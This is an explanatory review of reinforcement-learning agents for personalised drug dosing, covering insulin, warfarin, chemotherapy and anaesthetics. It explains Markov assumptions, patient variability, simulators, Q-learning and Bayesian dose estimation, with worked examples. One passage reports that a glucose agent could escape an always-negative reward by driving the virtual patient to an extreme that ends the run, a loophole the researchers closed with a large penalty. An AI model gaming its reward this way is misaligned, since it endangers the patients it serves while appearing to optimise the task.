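# Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning for personalised drug dosing: data needs, patient variability and failure modes

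## What does a dosing agent learn, and what counts as a patient model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score over time. In medicine it can produce a *dosing agent*, which repeatedly observes a patient and chooses or recommends the next dose. Such agents are most appealing for drugs with a narrow therapeutic window, where a small dosing error leaves the disease untreated or harms the patient. Researchers have built them for insulin, the blood thinner warfarin, chemotherapy, anaesthetics and several drugs used in intensive care.

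There are two main ways to build a dosing agent. A *model-free* agent learns a dosing rule from outcomes and does not predict the patient's response when it chooses a dose. A *model-based* agent chooses a dose by using a *patient model* to predict the consequences of the candidates. Here, a patient model is anything that explicitly predicts how a patient's measurements will respond, whether it is based on physiology or data. The two types are harder to distinguish than these definitions suggest, because pharmacologists and machine-learning researchers use the word "model" for different things.

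### A decision that repeats

Dosing is a cycle: observe the patient, give a dose, wait, observe again. The wait varies enormously from drug to drug.

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and must take it. Too little insulin causes high glucose and eventually chronic complications, while too much causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can end in coma or death (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*). A wearable sensor called a continuous glucose monitor takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, and an insulin pump can change its delivery just as often.

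Warfarin's effect is measured much less often than blood glucose. Doctors track it with the INR (international normalised ratio), a measure of how slowly blood clots. A healthy person's INR is about 1, according to Medical Genetics Summaries' *Warfarin Therapy and VKORC1 and CYP Genotype*, and treatment most often aims for 2 to 3. The patient risks a clot if the INR is below the target and a bleed if it is above. Taro (2022), a manufacturer of the drug, instructs prescribers to measure the INR daily until it is stable and then every one to four weeks. Even with weekly tests, a patient would need more than five years to produce as many readings as a glucose sensor does in a day.

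### State, action, reward, policy, value

Researchers usually write the cycle as a *Markov decision process*. The *state* $s$ describes the patient at the moment of decision, and the *action* $a$ is the dose. A transition function $P$ gives the probability of each next state, a *reward* $R$ scores the result, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of later rewards. Fox and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.99$ with five-minute steps, so a reward four hours away has about 62% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward a day away has about 6%.

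Dosing agents can have quite different tasks. The agent of Fox and colleagues controls all the insulin without being told when the patient eats. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022), the agent sets only the basal rate, the slow background supply, while a conventional formula calculates the bolus, the larger dose that covers a meal. The agent in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends boluses and meals to a simulated patient who may not comply. Results from agents with such different tasks are not directly comparable, even when the studies use the same simulator.

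The reward encodes medical judgement. *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose* (Xie, 2018) gives a simple example, with plus 1 for a glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), minus 1 above that range and minus 2 below it. Fox and colleagues preferred a smooth risk score that penalises a glucose of 70 as much as a glucose of 280, because low glucose develops fast. Their score is always negative, so an agent can stop the losses by driving the simulated patient to an extreme glucose level that ends the run. They prevented this by adding a penalty of 100,000 for any such ending. Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, found no widely adopted reward for glucose control and wrote their own, which also penalises high insulin doses.

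Because rewards differ so much, clinical measures allow fairer comparisons. The most common one for glucose is *time in range*, the share of time that glucose stays within its target interval, usually 70 to 180 mg/dL.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into a dose. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, and most methods rely on a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward. $V(s)$ estimates it for a state, and $Q(s,a)$ for a dose given in that state:

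$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The value of giving two units now is the immediate score plus the discounted value of the patient's next state, $s'$. Q-learning chooses doses using $Q$ alone, while actor-critic methods train a separate policy alongside the value function.

A value function predicts a score, so it can rank two units of insulin above four without any estimate of what the glucose will be in an hour. An agent with an elaborate value function therefore still counts as model-free.

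### Why the latest reading is not enough

The process is named after the *Markov assumption* that, given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. Drug dosing violates this assumption whenever the state holds only the latest measurement. According to Bristol-Myers Squibb's *COUMADIN TABLETS*, the label of a warfarin brand, the peak effect may come 72 to 96 hours after a dose, and a single dose acts for two to five days. So an INR of 1.8 on Thursday may still be climbing after a larger dose on Tuesday, or it may have settled. An agent that receives only the 1.8 cannot tell the two apart, and if it raises the dose while the INR is still climbing, the INR overshoots its target.

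Pharmacology divides the path from dose to effect into two parts. *Pharmacokinetics* covers how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes the drug, and *pharmacodynamics* covers the drug's effects on the body. Warfarin reaches its peak concentration in the blood within about four hours, so slow absorption explains very little of a three-day lag in its effect. Most of the lag is pharmacodynamic. The drug stops the liver from making active clotting factors, but the factors already in circulation have to decay first, and one of them, factor II, has a half-life of 60 hours. A *PK/PD model* uses equations to relate dose to concentration and concentration to effect, with parameters such as the rate of clearance that differ from person to person.

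Basu and colleagues repair the Markov assumption with a small piece of this pharmacology. They add one number to the state, a fading sum of past doses:

$$e_t = \lambda\, e_{t-1} + a_{t-1}, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the fraction of a dose's effect that survives each step. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a single dose of 4 units counts as 4 at the next step, then 2, then 1. The constant varies between patients. For example, the warfarin label gives an effective half-life of 20 to 60 hours, so 44% to 76% of a dose is still in the body a day later.

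In a simulation of one randomly chosen virtual patient with diabetes, this one number performed competitively with a recurrent neural network, which processes the whole history, and needed much less time and memory. The method assumes that doses add up independently and fade at a constant rate. It handles prolonged effects better than delayed ones because the sum is largest right after a dose, when warfarin, for example, has barely begun to work.

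Even a complete dosing history would not reveal everything about a patient's state. Fox and colleagues therefore treat dosing as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent receives noisy observations instead of the true state. The true state in their simulator has 13 variables, but the agent receives only the sensor's glucose reading and the insulin delivered. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* describes as a noisy proxy for blood glucose. The agent also receives no information about meals. To compensate, Fox and colleagues give it the past four hours of both series, 96 numbers in all, and use a recurrent network to infer the rest. They chose four hours because it worked well in practice. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) also uses four hours, on the grounds that insulin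 and carbohydrate remain active for at most that long.

### Differences between patients and within one

*Inter-patient variability* means differences between people in their response to the same dose. Warfarin is a well-known example, because variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, strongly affect how much a person needs. The official US dosing table, reproduced in Medical Genetics Summaries, lists expected maintenance doses of 5 to 7 mg a day for some combinations of variants and 0.5 to 2 mg for others. Known clinical, lifestyle and genetic factors account for roughly half of the variability in dose. An agent could in principle use those factors, taken from the patient's file, to predict that half before the first tablet, but it could learn about the rest only from the patient's response to treatment.

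*Intra-patient variability* means changes over time in one person's response. Ruan, Thabit and colleagues measured it in *Variability of insulin requirements over 12-weeks of closed-loop insulin delivery*, which followed 32 adults with type 1 diabetes who used an automated insulin system at home. Overnight insulin needs ranged from about 50% to 300% of the amounts that specialists had set beforehand. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 31% for nights and 17% for whole days. Exercise, illness, stress, the evening meal and a fresh infusion site may contribute, and a dosing agent observes few of these.

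Both kinds of variability can cause *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it is used in.

### Three things called a "model"

Pharmacologists normally use "model" to mean physiological equations with fitted parameters. *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach* (2023) outlines the usual procedure, which is to estimate an individual patient's parameters from their measurements by Bayesian updating, simulate a range of feasible dosing schedules, and pick the best. An agent that works like this is model-based. So is *model predictive control*, which uses a model to plan several steps ahead, acts on only the first step, and then plans again.

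A neural network that predicts measurements is also a patient model, although its parameters have no physiological meaning. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) concerns such networks for people with type 1 diabetes. A network like this becomes part of a model-based agent only when a program uses its predictions to compare doses.

Researchers may also use a patient simulator only for training, as Fox and colleagues did with their insulin agent. During training, the agent gives a dose, a physiological simulator computes the next glucose value, and an actor-critic algorithm adjusts the networks based on the reward. After training, the policy network takes four hours of readings and returns a dose in a single pass, without running physiological equations or forecasting glucose. The agent is therefore model-free in use, although a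 physiological model generated all its training experience.

The propofol agent in *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach* has the same structure. Propofol is an anaesthetic, and the agent decides every five seconds whether to give a dose, so there are more than 16 million possible dosing sequences in two minutes. The agent learns by Q-learning, a model-free algorithm, from experience that a PK/PD model generates. The paper's title still calls reinforcement learning "model-based", in the pharmacologist's sense. Some papers also call the trained agent itself a model. *Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing* compares a "Regression model", a "Deep RL model" and a "PKPD model" for warfarin, and the "Deep RL model" is an agent that recommends doses.

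An agent is model-based if it predicts the patient's response when it chooses a dose. The agent of Basu and colleagues is therefore model-free, even though $\lambda$ comes from pharmacokinetics, because the sum only represents what remains of earlier doses. A model-free agent can still depend on modelling assumptions. If the physiology in the training simulator is wrong, the policy can learn the error, and at the bedside the agent makes no forecast that could be checked against the patient's next reading.

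### Where the experience comes from

An agent can learn on the patient, in a simulator or from records, and this choice is separate from the choice between model-free and model-based.

An agent that learns on the patient tries doses and observes what happens. HeartSteps, a phone app discussed in *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach*, learns this way with walking suggestions instead of drugs. Its reward is the number of steps the user takes in the following 30 minutes. A useless suggestion does no harm, whereas a trial dose of insulin can. Even so, the app's designers added simple simulated experience to the real data so that it would learn faster. They wanted better *sample efficiency*, which for a dosing agent means needing less experience to reach a given quality of dosing.

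Dosing mistakes in a simulator harm no one, and long periods of treatment can be simulated quickly. *Diabetes Technology*, a review, reports that simulating a day of automated insulin control takes under two seconds, so a year takes about twelve minutes. It also cautions that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people.

*Offline learning* uses records of past treatment and tries no new doses. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* used data from 28,232 people who took warfarin in four large clinical trials, with a median follow-up of 22 months. The data contained 892,333 pairs of dose and response, or about 32 per person, while a glucose sensor collects 32 readings in under three hours.

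An offline dataset can come from a simulator rather than from real patients. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* used simulated data, which let the researchers control the size and quality of the dataset and test the finished agent directly.

### The UVA/Padova simulator

Most of the insulin studies above use the UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator, software from the Universities of Virginia and Padova that models the gut, glucose and insulin with differential equations. A *virtual patient* is one set of parameters for those equations, representing one person. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) report in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for preclinical animal trials of certain insulin treatments. The full version has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults,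 100 adolescents and 100 children. Daily insulin needs among the adults in the 2013 version vary about fourfold, from 0.27 to 1.19 units per kilogram of body weight.

Part of that variety is assumed. When the developers built the first version, they had reliable parameter distributions only for adults without diabetes, so they kept the spread and correlations from that group and shifted the averages. For example, they made children more sensitive to insulin and adolescents less so.

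Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use Xie's free Python version, which reproduces the 2008 simulator with 30 virtual patients, ten from each age group. The 2008 equations are weakest at low glucose. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* reports that their rate of hypoglycaemia did not entirely match the rate in clinical trials, and that the developers revised that part in 2013. Dosing errors do their quickest harm at low glucose, so results showing almost no hypoglycaemia in the open version are somewhat suspect.

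The simulator also handles change over time poorly. Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions for single-meal scenarios only. A user can simulate several meals, but they say the results "would not be realistic" because no parameter changes over time. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the same meal therefore produces an identical glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. A 2017 version introduced variation within the day, but its official release has no academic licence. Researchers who want a patient that changes therefore often add the variation themselves, so how much a virtual patient varies from day to day is partly their decision. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, sets the variability of insulin sensitivity at 30% for adults and 20%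 for adolescents, and has the virtual patients underestimate their carbohydrates by up to 30% or overestimate them by up to 10%.

Many experiments use only some of the 30 virtual patients. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* trained and evaluated its agent on three, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) used nine. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) split all 30 into 18 for training, six for validation and six for the final test (two adults, two adolescents and two children).

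## How does a model-free agent learn a dose?

Q-learning, the simplest model-free method that dosing researchers use, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward for each dose in each state. After every dose it corrects one of those estimates:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the patient's new state. The "max" term is the agent's current estimate of the value of the best dose in that state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

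Suppose an agent estimates the value of giving two units of insulin at a glucose of 160 mg/dL as −4. It gives the two units and receives a reward of −2, and its highest estimate for any dose in the patient's new state is −5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the updated estimate is −2 + 0.9 × (−5) = −6.5, which is 2.5 below the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way to the target, to −4.25.

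The agent has learned that two units at 160 are slightly worse than it had estimated, but not how far or how quickly the glucose moved, or whether insulin was the cause. It used the new reading only to look up the −5. If the glucose had gone too high instead of too low, with the same reward and the same next value, the correction would have been identical. The agent also cannot work out from this experience what one unit would have done.

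Learning this way takes many attempts. If every later attempt also gave a target of −6.5, the agent would need 22 attempts in all to close 90% of the gap between its original estimate and that target. Delayed effects take even longer to learn. If glucose drops too low two hours after a dose, the penalty comes 24 five-minute steps later. Basic Q-learning first lowers the value of the state just before the low, then on a later attempt the value of the state before that, and so on back to the dose.

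The agent must also explore, which means sometimes giving a dose other than the one it currently rates best. Otherwise it would never retry a dose that it rated poorly at first. In a toy task, Basu and colleagues had their agents act at random 90% of the time at first and reduced this to 5% over 10,000 practice runs. An agent could not choose a person's insulin doses at random like this.

Glucose is continuous, so a table can't have an entry for every state. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state and returns one value per dose. Each correction to the network also changes the values of similar states, which speeds up learning but can make it unstable. A DQN also stores past steps and reuses them in training. Basu and colleagues stored 100,000 steps and trained on random batches of 512.

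### An agent that adjusts insulin once a day

Q-learning has to compare every available dose. That is easy with six doses but awkward when the dose can be any number. *Actor-critic* methods avoid the comparison by splitting the agent in two. The *actor* is the policy, which outputs the dose directly. The *critic* is a value function, which judges the result by computing an error much like the one in Q-learning:

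$$\delta = c + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

This version uses a cost $c$ instead of a reward, so lower is better. A negative $\delta$ means the outcome was better than the critic's estimate, and the actor shifts towards the action it just took. It shifts away from that action when $\delta$ is positive.

Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016), in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, built an actor-critic agent for type 1 diabetes that adjusts treatment settings normally set by doctors instead of choosing each dose. Once a day it changes the person's basal rate and insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, which converts the carbohydrate in a meal into a bolus. They chose a daily cycle partly because the glucose sensor can lag by 30 minutes and insulin absorption by another 20. They also argued that frequent updates would follow rapid swings in glucose and miss the person's general needs.

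The state consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $x_1$, measures how far the day's glucose rose above 180 mg/dL on average, and the second, $x_2$, how far it fell below 70. The cost is a weighted sum of the two. In the paper's text, lows count ten times as much as highs, but in its parameter list the two have equal weight.

The actor's output is a percentage change in each setting, which it builds from a learned rule, a fixed rule and some noise:

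$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{fixed}} + \text{noise}$$

The actor learns the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The fixed rule, a safety measure, proposes raising the basal rate by a fraction $0.1x_1$ after a day with highs only and cutting it by $0.1x_2$ after any day with lows. If a day has $x_1 = 0.3$ and no lows, and $\theta_1 = 0.2$, the learned rule proposes a rise of 6% and the fixed rule 3%. A basal rate of 1 unit an hour then becomes 1.045, midway between the two proposals, before the noise is added.

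The agent explores through the noise. If the noise raises the basal rate slightly more than the two rules proposed, and the cost is then lower than the critic estimated, the actor increases $\theta_1$ and responds more strongly to high glucose in future. The noise shrinks to zero when glucose stays in range, so the agent stops experimenting on a well-controlled patient. The drawback is that it experiments most after the days with the worst glucose control.

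### How information transfer sets the starting point

The right percentage change depends on insulin sensitivity, or how far one unit lowers a person's glucose. Measuring this properly takes a slow and costly clinical test. Daskalaki and colleagues instead estimate it from four days of sensor and pump data using *transfer entropy*, a measure of how much one signal helps to predict another:

$$TE = \sum p(G_t, G_{t-1}, I_{t-d})\,\log\frac{p(G_t \mid G_{t-1}, I_{t-d})}{p(G_t \mid G_{t-1})}$$

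$G$ is glucose, $I$ is the insulin active in the body, and the delay $d$ is 20 minutes. The fraction compares two predictions of the current glucose, one based on the previous glucose and the earlier insulin, and one based on the previous glucose alone. If insulin adds no information, the two predictions agree, so the logarithm and the transfer entropy are both zero.

The actor's starting weights are $\theta_1 = 0.1/TE$ and $\theta_2 = -0.2/TE$, where $TE$ is the person's transfer entropy. A person with a transfer entropy of 1 would start at 0.1 and −0.2, and a person with 0.5 at 0.2 and −0.4. The agent therefore starts with smaller corrections for someone whose glucose follows insulin closely than for someone whose glucose barely responds. Four days of data were enough to estimate transfer entropy because estimates from longer records correlated with one another at above 99%.

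The agent is still model-free because it never compares doses using predicted glucose, even though transfer entropy involves predicting glucose from insulin. It does rely on some pharmacology, because Daskalaki and colleagues calculated the active insulin using a standard estimate of how much of each bolus is still working.

### What happened to the virtual patients

Daskalaki and colleagues tested the agent only on virtual patients, in the UVA/Padova simulator. They used the 30-patient version but dropped two children whose glucose fluctuated excessively. Each run with the agent lasted 14 days: four on fixed settings to collect data, five of learning, and five of evaluation. The agent was told about each meal 30 minutes ahead, with a carbohydrate count that could be up to 50% too high or too low. They compared the agent with the simulator's own optimised settings, which stayed fixed for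 four days.

| Virtual patients | Treatment | 70–180 mg/dL | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Fixed settings | 97.2% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Adults | Agent | 96.3% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Adolescents | Fixed settings | 86.4% | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| Adolescents | Agent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 17.6% |
| Children | Fixed settings | 74.8% | 20.8% | 4.5% |
| Children | Agent | 79.2% | 1.3% | 19.4% |

The agent mostly reduced the time patients spent with low glucose and increased the time they spent with high glucose. This was a very good change for the children, who had spent a fifth of their time below 70 mg/dL, but time in range fell in adults and adolescents.

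The personal tuning made only a modest difference. When the actor's weights started at zero, the children spent 2.4% of their time below 70, compared with 1.3% with tuning, and the adults spent 0.3%, compared with 0.2%. Tuning did not help the adolescents. An actor with zero weights starts with only the fixed rule and noise, yet it still removed most of the lows. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a sensible hand-written rule that the agent applies every day. No experiment ran that rule without the learning, so the contribution of each is unknown.

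Daskalaki and colleagues then tested the agent on 100 virtual adults, who spent 95.7% of the time in range and 0.27% below 70. In a harder version, where insulin sensitivity dropped every morning and rose with exercise three days a week, they spent 93.0% of the time in range and again 0.27% below 70. This result excludes two adults whose glucose had already fallen below 40 on the fixed settings and whose low glucose the agent could not correct.

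The same group in Bern later adapted the agent for people who inject insulin and measure their glucose with finger pricks (Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues, 2025, *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning*). They kept the transfer entropy but removed the random noise, which made learning more stable. They simulated 90 days for 101 virtual adults with type 1 diabetes and 101 with type 2. In type 1, time in range was 80.1% with the agent and 70.6% with a standard dose calculator, while time below 70 mg/dL was 0.9% with the agent and 4.4% with the calculator. The results for type 2 were similar.

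The longer simulation also shows how slowly such an agent learns. In type 1 diabetes, its advantage in time in range was 2.4 percentage points over the first four weeks and 13.0 over the last four. That advantage was partly due to the standard calculator using a fixed formula throughout, whereas a clinician would normally revise a patient's settings over three months. The virtual patients also followed every recommendation.

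### Why lasting effects confuse a value function

An agent that doses every few minutes can score a dose before most of the insulin has acted. Scoring a whole day at once reduces this problem for meal boluses, because most of their effect occurs before the agent calculates the score.

Two units of insulin can have different effects at the same glucose reading of 160. They bring glucose down to 120 if no other insulin is active, but push it below 70 if four units from an hour ago are still working. If the state holds only the reading, Q-learning gives the dose a single estimate in both situations, which falls between the two correct values and is wrong for both. More experience does not help, because both situations keep occurring. The estimate also depends on how often the agent doses, because an agent that doses often will usually reach 160 with insulin already active.

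The delay in a drug's effect causes a related error. If the agent gives a second dose before the first has started to work, it initially assigns the penalty for the resulting low to the second dose, although the first contributed just as much.

Basu and colleagues' fading sum, the *effective action*, accounts for lasting effects but not delay. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a dose of 5 units followed by two doses of zero gives sums of 5, 4 and 3.2. Adding the sum to the state leaves the learning rule unchanged but lets the agent learn separate values for a glucose of 160 with 3.2 units still active and a glucose of 160 with none.

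The first test of the idea was a toy task in which an agent pushes a block across a slippery floor and receives the block's position but not its speed. A push still affects the block after it ends, as a dose still affects a patient after it is given. Q-learning with the effective action consistently beat Q-learning without it.

The glucose experiment used one virtual adult, six doses from 0 to 5 units, and a sensor without noise. Each run ended as soon as glucose left the band from 70 to 200 mg/dL. A plain DQN, which received only the current glucose, earned slightly more reward than a hand-written dosing schedule. Adding the effective action raised its reward to about the level of a recurrent agent. Training for 10,000 runs took 129 minutes with the effective action and 360 with the recurrent network. The DQN with the effective action used only about 7% less memory than the recurrent agent.

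These scores are relative, and all three agents eventually failed in every one of the ten test runs Basu and colleagues gave them. The plain DQN repeatedly gave one unit, and all ten of its runs ended with glucose below 70. The recurrent agent ended four runs below 70 and six above 200. The agent with the effective action gave one unit at a time and paused while earlier insulin was still active, and all ten of its runs ended above 200. High glucose is less dangerous than low glucose in the short term, but it is still poor control. Basu and colleagues suggest that smaller doses might help, since one unit was the smallest dose the agent could give.

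### The decay rate is pharmacology

An agent that is given $\lambda$ has pharmacological information that plain Q-learning lacks, but a wrong value can mislead it. Suppose the true $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the agent uses 0.8. By the tenth step after a dose of 5 units, the agent's sum has fallen to 0.7 units, although 1.9 are still active. The agent would then tend to give too much because, like an agent with no record of past doses, it doesn't fully account for the drug still active.

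Basu and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.99$ by trying several values, not from pharmacological measurements. This is easy in a simulator, but retraining an agent for each candidate value is impossible on a patient, so a real system would need a published value or an estimate from the patient's own data. The choice also affects the comparison with the recurrent agent, which received only the past 15 steps. With $\lambda = 0.99$, 86% of a dose still counts after 15 steps, so the effective action included information about earlier doses that the recurrent agent no longer received.

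Other researchers build more pharmacology into the agent's inputs. The agents in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* receive 14 inputs, including the bolus insulin still active, which the simulator computes with a fixed decay curve, and the carbohydrate not yet absorbed.

### Giving the agent a longer history

A designer who does not want to specify a decay rate can give the agent a history of past readings and doses and let it learn what matters. Choosing the length of that history is difficult, because the Markov assumption still fails if it is too short, while too long a history adds irrelevant inputs that make learning from a small dataset less reliable.

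Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, used two statistical tests to check whether older data still helped to predict the next hour once the most recent hours were known. The data came from six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks and included hourly averages of glucose, calorie intake and exercise, along with insulin doses. Both tests rejected the Markov assumption for histories of one, two and three hours, and neither rejected it for four hours or more. This supports the four-hour window of Fox and colleagues.

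Shi also learned a dosing policy for each length of history and estimated its total reward from the records of people left out of training. The estimate was −90.8 with one hour of history and −52.6 with four, the best of the ten lengths. Most of the gain came from the second hour, which brought the estimate to −57.5. Beyond that, the estimates rise and fall without a clear pattern, as one might expect with six people. None of these policies was used to treat anyone.

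Designers have not settled on how much history a controller should receive. The controller in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) receives one hour of glucose readings, insulin doses and meal announcements, even though the paper notes that insulin can take hours to absorb and clear. A separate safety layer limits the insulin active in the body. Basu has moved from the single sum to a history in *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), written with Kondrup and colleagues. That study uses up to 15 nine-minute steps of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate, together with a learned patient model.

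### Recurrent agents and hidden damage

A recurrent network processes a patient's history one step at a time and carries forward a compact summary. It learns from the reward what to keep in that summary, so nobody has to specify how the drug leaves the body. In principle, it can also track information unrelated to leftover drug.

Kiram, Youkana and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability*, tested this in a simulator of cancer treatment. Four equations describe the numbers of healthy, tumour and immune cells and the drug concentration in the blood. Chemotherapy kills all three kinds of cell. At each step the agent chooses a dose $u$ and receives the reward

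$$r = \frac{N}{N_0} - \frac{T}{T_0} - u$$

where $N$ and $T$ are the current numbers of healthy and tumour cells and $N_0$ and $T_0$ are the starting numbers. A run ends with a penalty if healthy cells fall below 70% of their starting number.

In the easier version of the task, the agent observed all four quantities. The harder version hid the number of healthy cells, added noise to the other three measurements and made the disease evolve with some randomness. The researchers compared an actor-critic method called TD3 with a recurrent version of it, training each ten times from different random starting points.

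With full information, memory made little difference to the average total reward, which was 389 for the recurrent agent and 368 for the memoryless one. In the harder version, the recurrent agent still earned 380, while the memoryless one fell to −50, with a standard deviation of 252 across the ten training runs. A second recurrent method averaged 308 and a second memoryless one −154. The recurrent TD3 agent gave more drug early on and then tapered it, and it eliminated the simulated tumour more consistently.

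The plain agent in this simulator failed even though it received a noisy measurement of the drug concentration, so a record of leftover drug would not have been enough. It could not distinguish a patient whose healthy cells had recovered from one close to the safety limit. Because the researchers introduced the hidden count and both kinds of noise together, their results do not show how much each contributed to the failure.

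Besides measurements and doses, the recurrent TD3 agent received its past rewards, which a clinic could not compute without first counting the patient's healthy cells. This count was hidden from the agent, but the reward formula can be rearranged to give $N/N_0 = r + T/T_0 + u$. The agent could therefore have recovered the number of healthy cells, $N$, almost directly from the reward $r$, the dose $u$ and a noisy measurement of the tumour, $T$. It is unclear how much of the agent's advantage came from having past rewards as an input.

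Kiram and colleagues also kept the PK/PD parameters fixed, so every run simulated the same virtual patient. The recurrent agent learned to track that patient's changing condition but never had to infer how a new patient responds to the drug.

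## How does a model-based agent choose a dose?

A model-based agent can make its predictions using pharmacological equations fitted to the patient, or using a program that has learned from data which measurements follow which doses.

In the pharmacological approach, researchers first fit a PK/PD model to measurements from a group of patients. This gives typical parameter values, the effect of features such as body weight, and the variation between patients that those features don't explain. *Recommended approaches for integration of population pharmacokinetic modelling with precision dosing* (Berezowska, Hayden and colleagues, 2024) describes how dosing software applies such a model to a new patient. Before any blood test, the software uses the typical parameters for someone with the same features. After a test, it updates them by Bayes' rule, which combines the distribution of parameters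 in the population (the *prior*) with the patient's measurement to give a revised distribution (the *posterior*). It then searches for the dose that brings the updated model to the target.

### What one blood test can do

Suppose a patient receives a drug by continuous infusion at 50 mg/h. Clearance is the volume of blood the body clears of the drug each hour. Once the level is steady, the body removes the drug as fast as the infusion supplies it, so the level equals the infusion rate divided by the clearance. The typical clearance is 5 L/h, which gives an expected level of 10 mg/L. The logarithm of clearance has a standard deviation of 0.3 across the population, so 95% of people have a clearance between 2.8 and 9.0 L/h.

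The laboratory measures 14 mg/L, with an error of about 10%. At face value, this patient's clearance is 50/14, or 3.57 L/h. But part of the surprise may be measurement error, since so low a clearance is fairly unusual. Most dosing software settles on the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate, the single most probable set of parameters. *Free and Open-Source Posologyr Software for Bayesian Dose Individualization* gives the formula that such software minimises, which penalises both a poor fit to the measurements and distance from the population values. For this patient, leaving out a constant, it is

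$$\frac{\left(\ln 14 - \ln \frac{50}{CL}\right)^2}{0.1^2} + \frac{\left(\ln CL - \ln 5\right)^2}{0.3^2}$$

where $CL$ is the clearance. At 5 L/h the sum is 11.3, all of it from the poor fit. At 3.57 L/h it is 1.26, all of it from the distance to the population value. The lowest sum, 1.13, is at about 3.7 L/h. To hold the level at 10 mg/L, the infusion should then run at 3.7 × 10, or about 37 mg/h.

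One test has cut the dose by a quarter and narrowed the 95% range for clearance from 2.8–9.0 to 3.1–4.4 L/h. A second test of the same quality would add much less, narrowing the range to about 3.2–4.2 L/h if it agreed with the first. With a less accurate test, one with an error of 30%, the measurement and the prior would count equally, and the estimate would fall only to 4.2 L/h.

The Q-learning agent in the earlier example needed 22 attempts to move one estimate 90% of the way to its target. Here a single measurement moves the clearance estimate 90% of the way on the logarithmic scale. It also revises the predicted level at every other infusion rate, including rates the patient has never received. This is possible because the equation already relates level to dose and clearance, so the agent only has to learn the clearance.

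The procedure is the same in real cases, though there are more unknowns and the blood sample may come before the drug level is steady. Berezowska and colleagues report that even one timed sample can make predictions markedly more accurate than using the patient's features alone. The software can also repeat the update. In *Optimizing Predictive Performance of Bayesian Forecasting for Vancomycin Concentration*, which concerns an antibiotic in intensive care, each estimate becomes the centre of the prior for the next batch of measurements.

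If a patient differs greatly from the people whose data were used to build the model, the prior pulls the estimate towards the wrong value. Software can flatten the prior, which gives the patient's own data more weight but risks fitting the noise in them. It can also run several published models and average their results, weighted by how well each fits the patient.

### When the equation is wrong

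In the example, the level is proportional to the dose. For some drugs it isn't, because the enzymes that break the drug down have a maximum rate. Suppose they reach half that rate at 10 mg/L. A level of 14 mg/L at 50 mg/h is compatible with this, so the blood test would not reveal the problem. But at 37 mg/h the level would fall to 7.6 mg/L instead of 10, and the correct dose would have been 43 mg/h.

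Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues (2026), in *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing*, measured how this mistake affects predictions for tacrolimus, a drug that prevents the rejection of transplanted kidneys. They simulated patients whose elimination of the drug saturates and estimated each patient's parameters from three blood samples, once with the correct equations and once with equations that assume proportionality. The table gives the median error in predicted exposure, the total amount of drug in the blood over a dosing interval, for 1,100 virtual patients.

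| Equations used for Bayesian estimation | Error at the dose received | Error at a different dose |
|---|---|---|
| Saturable elimination (correct) | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| Proportional elimination (wrong) | 8.7% | 29.5% |

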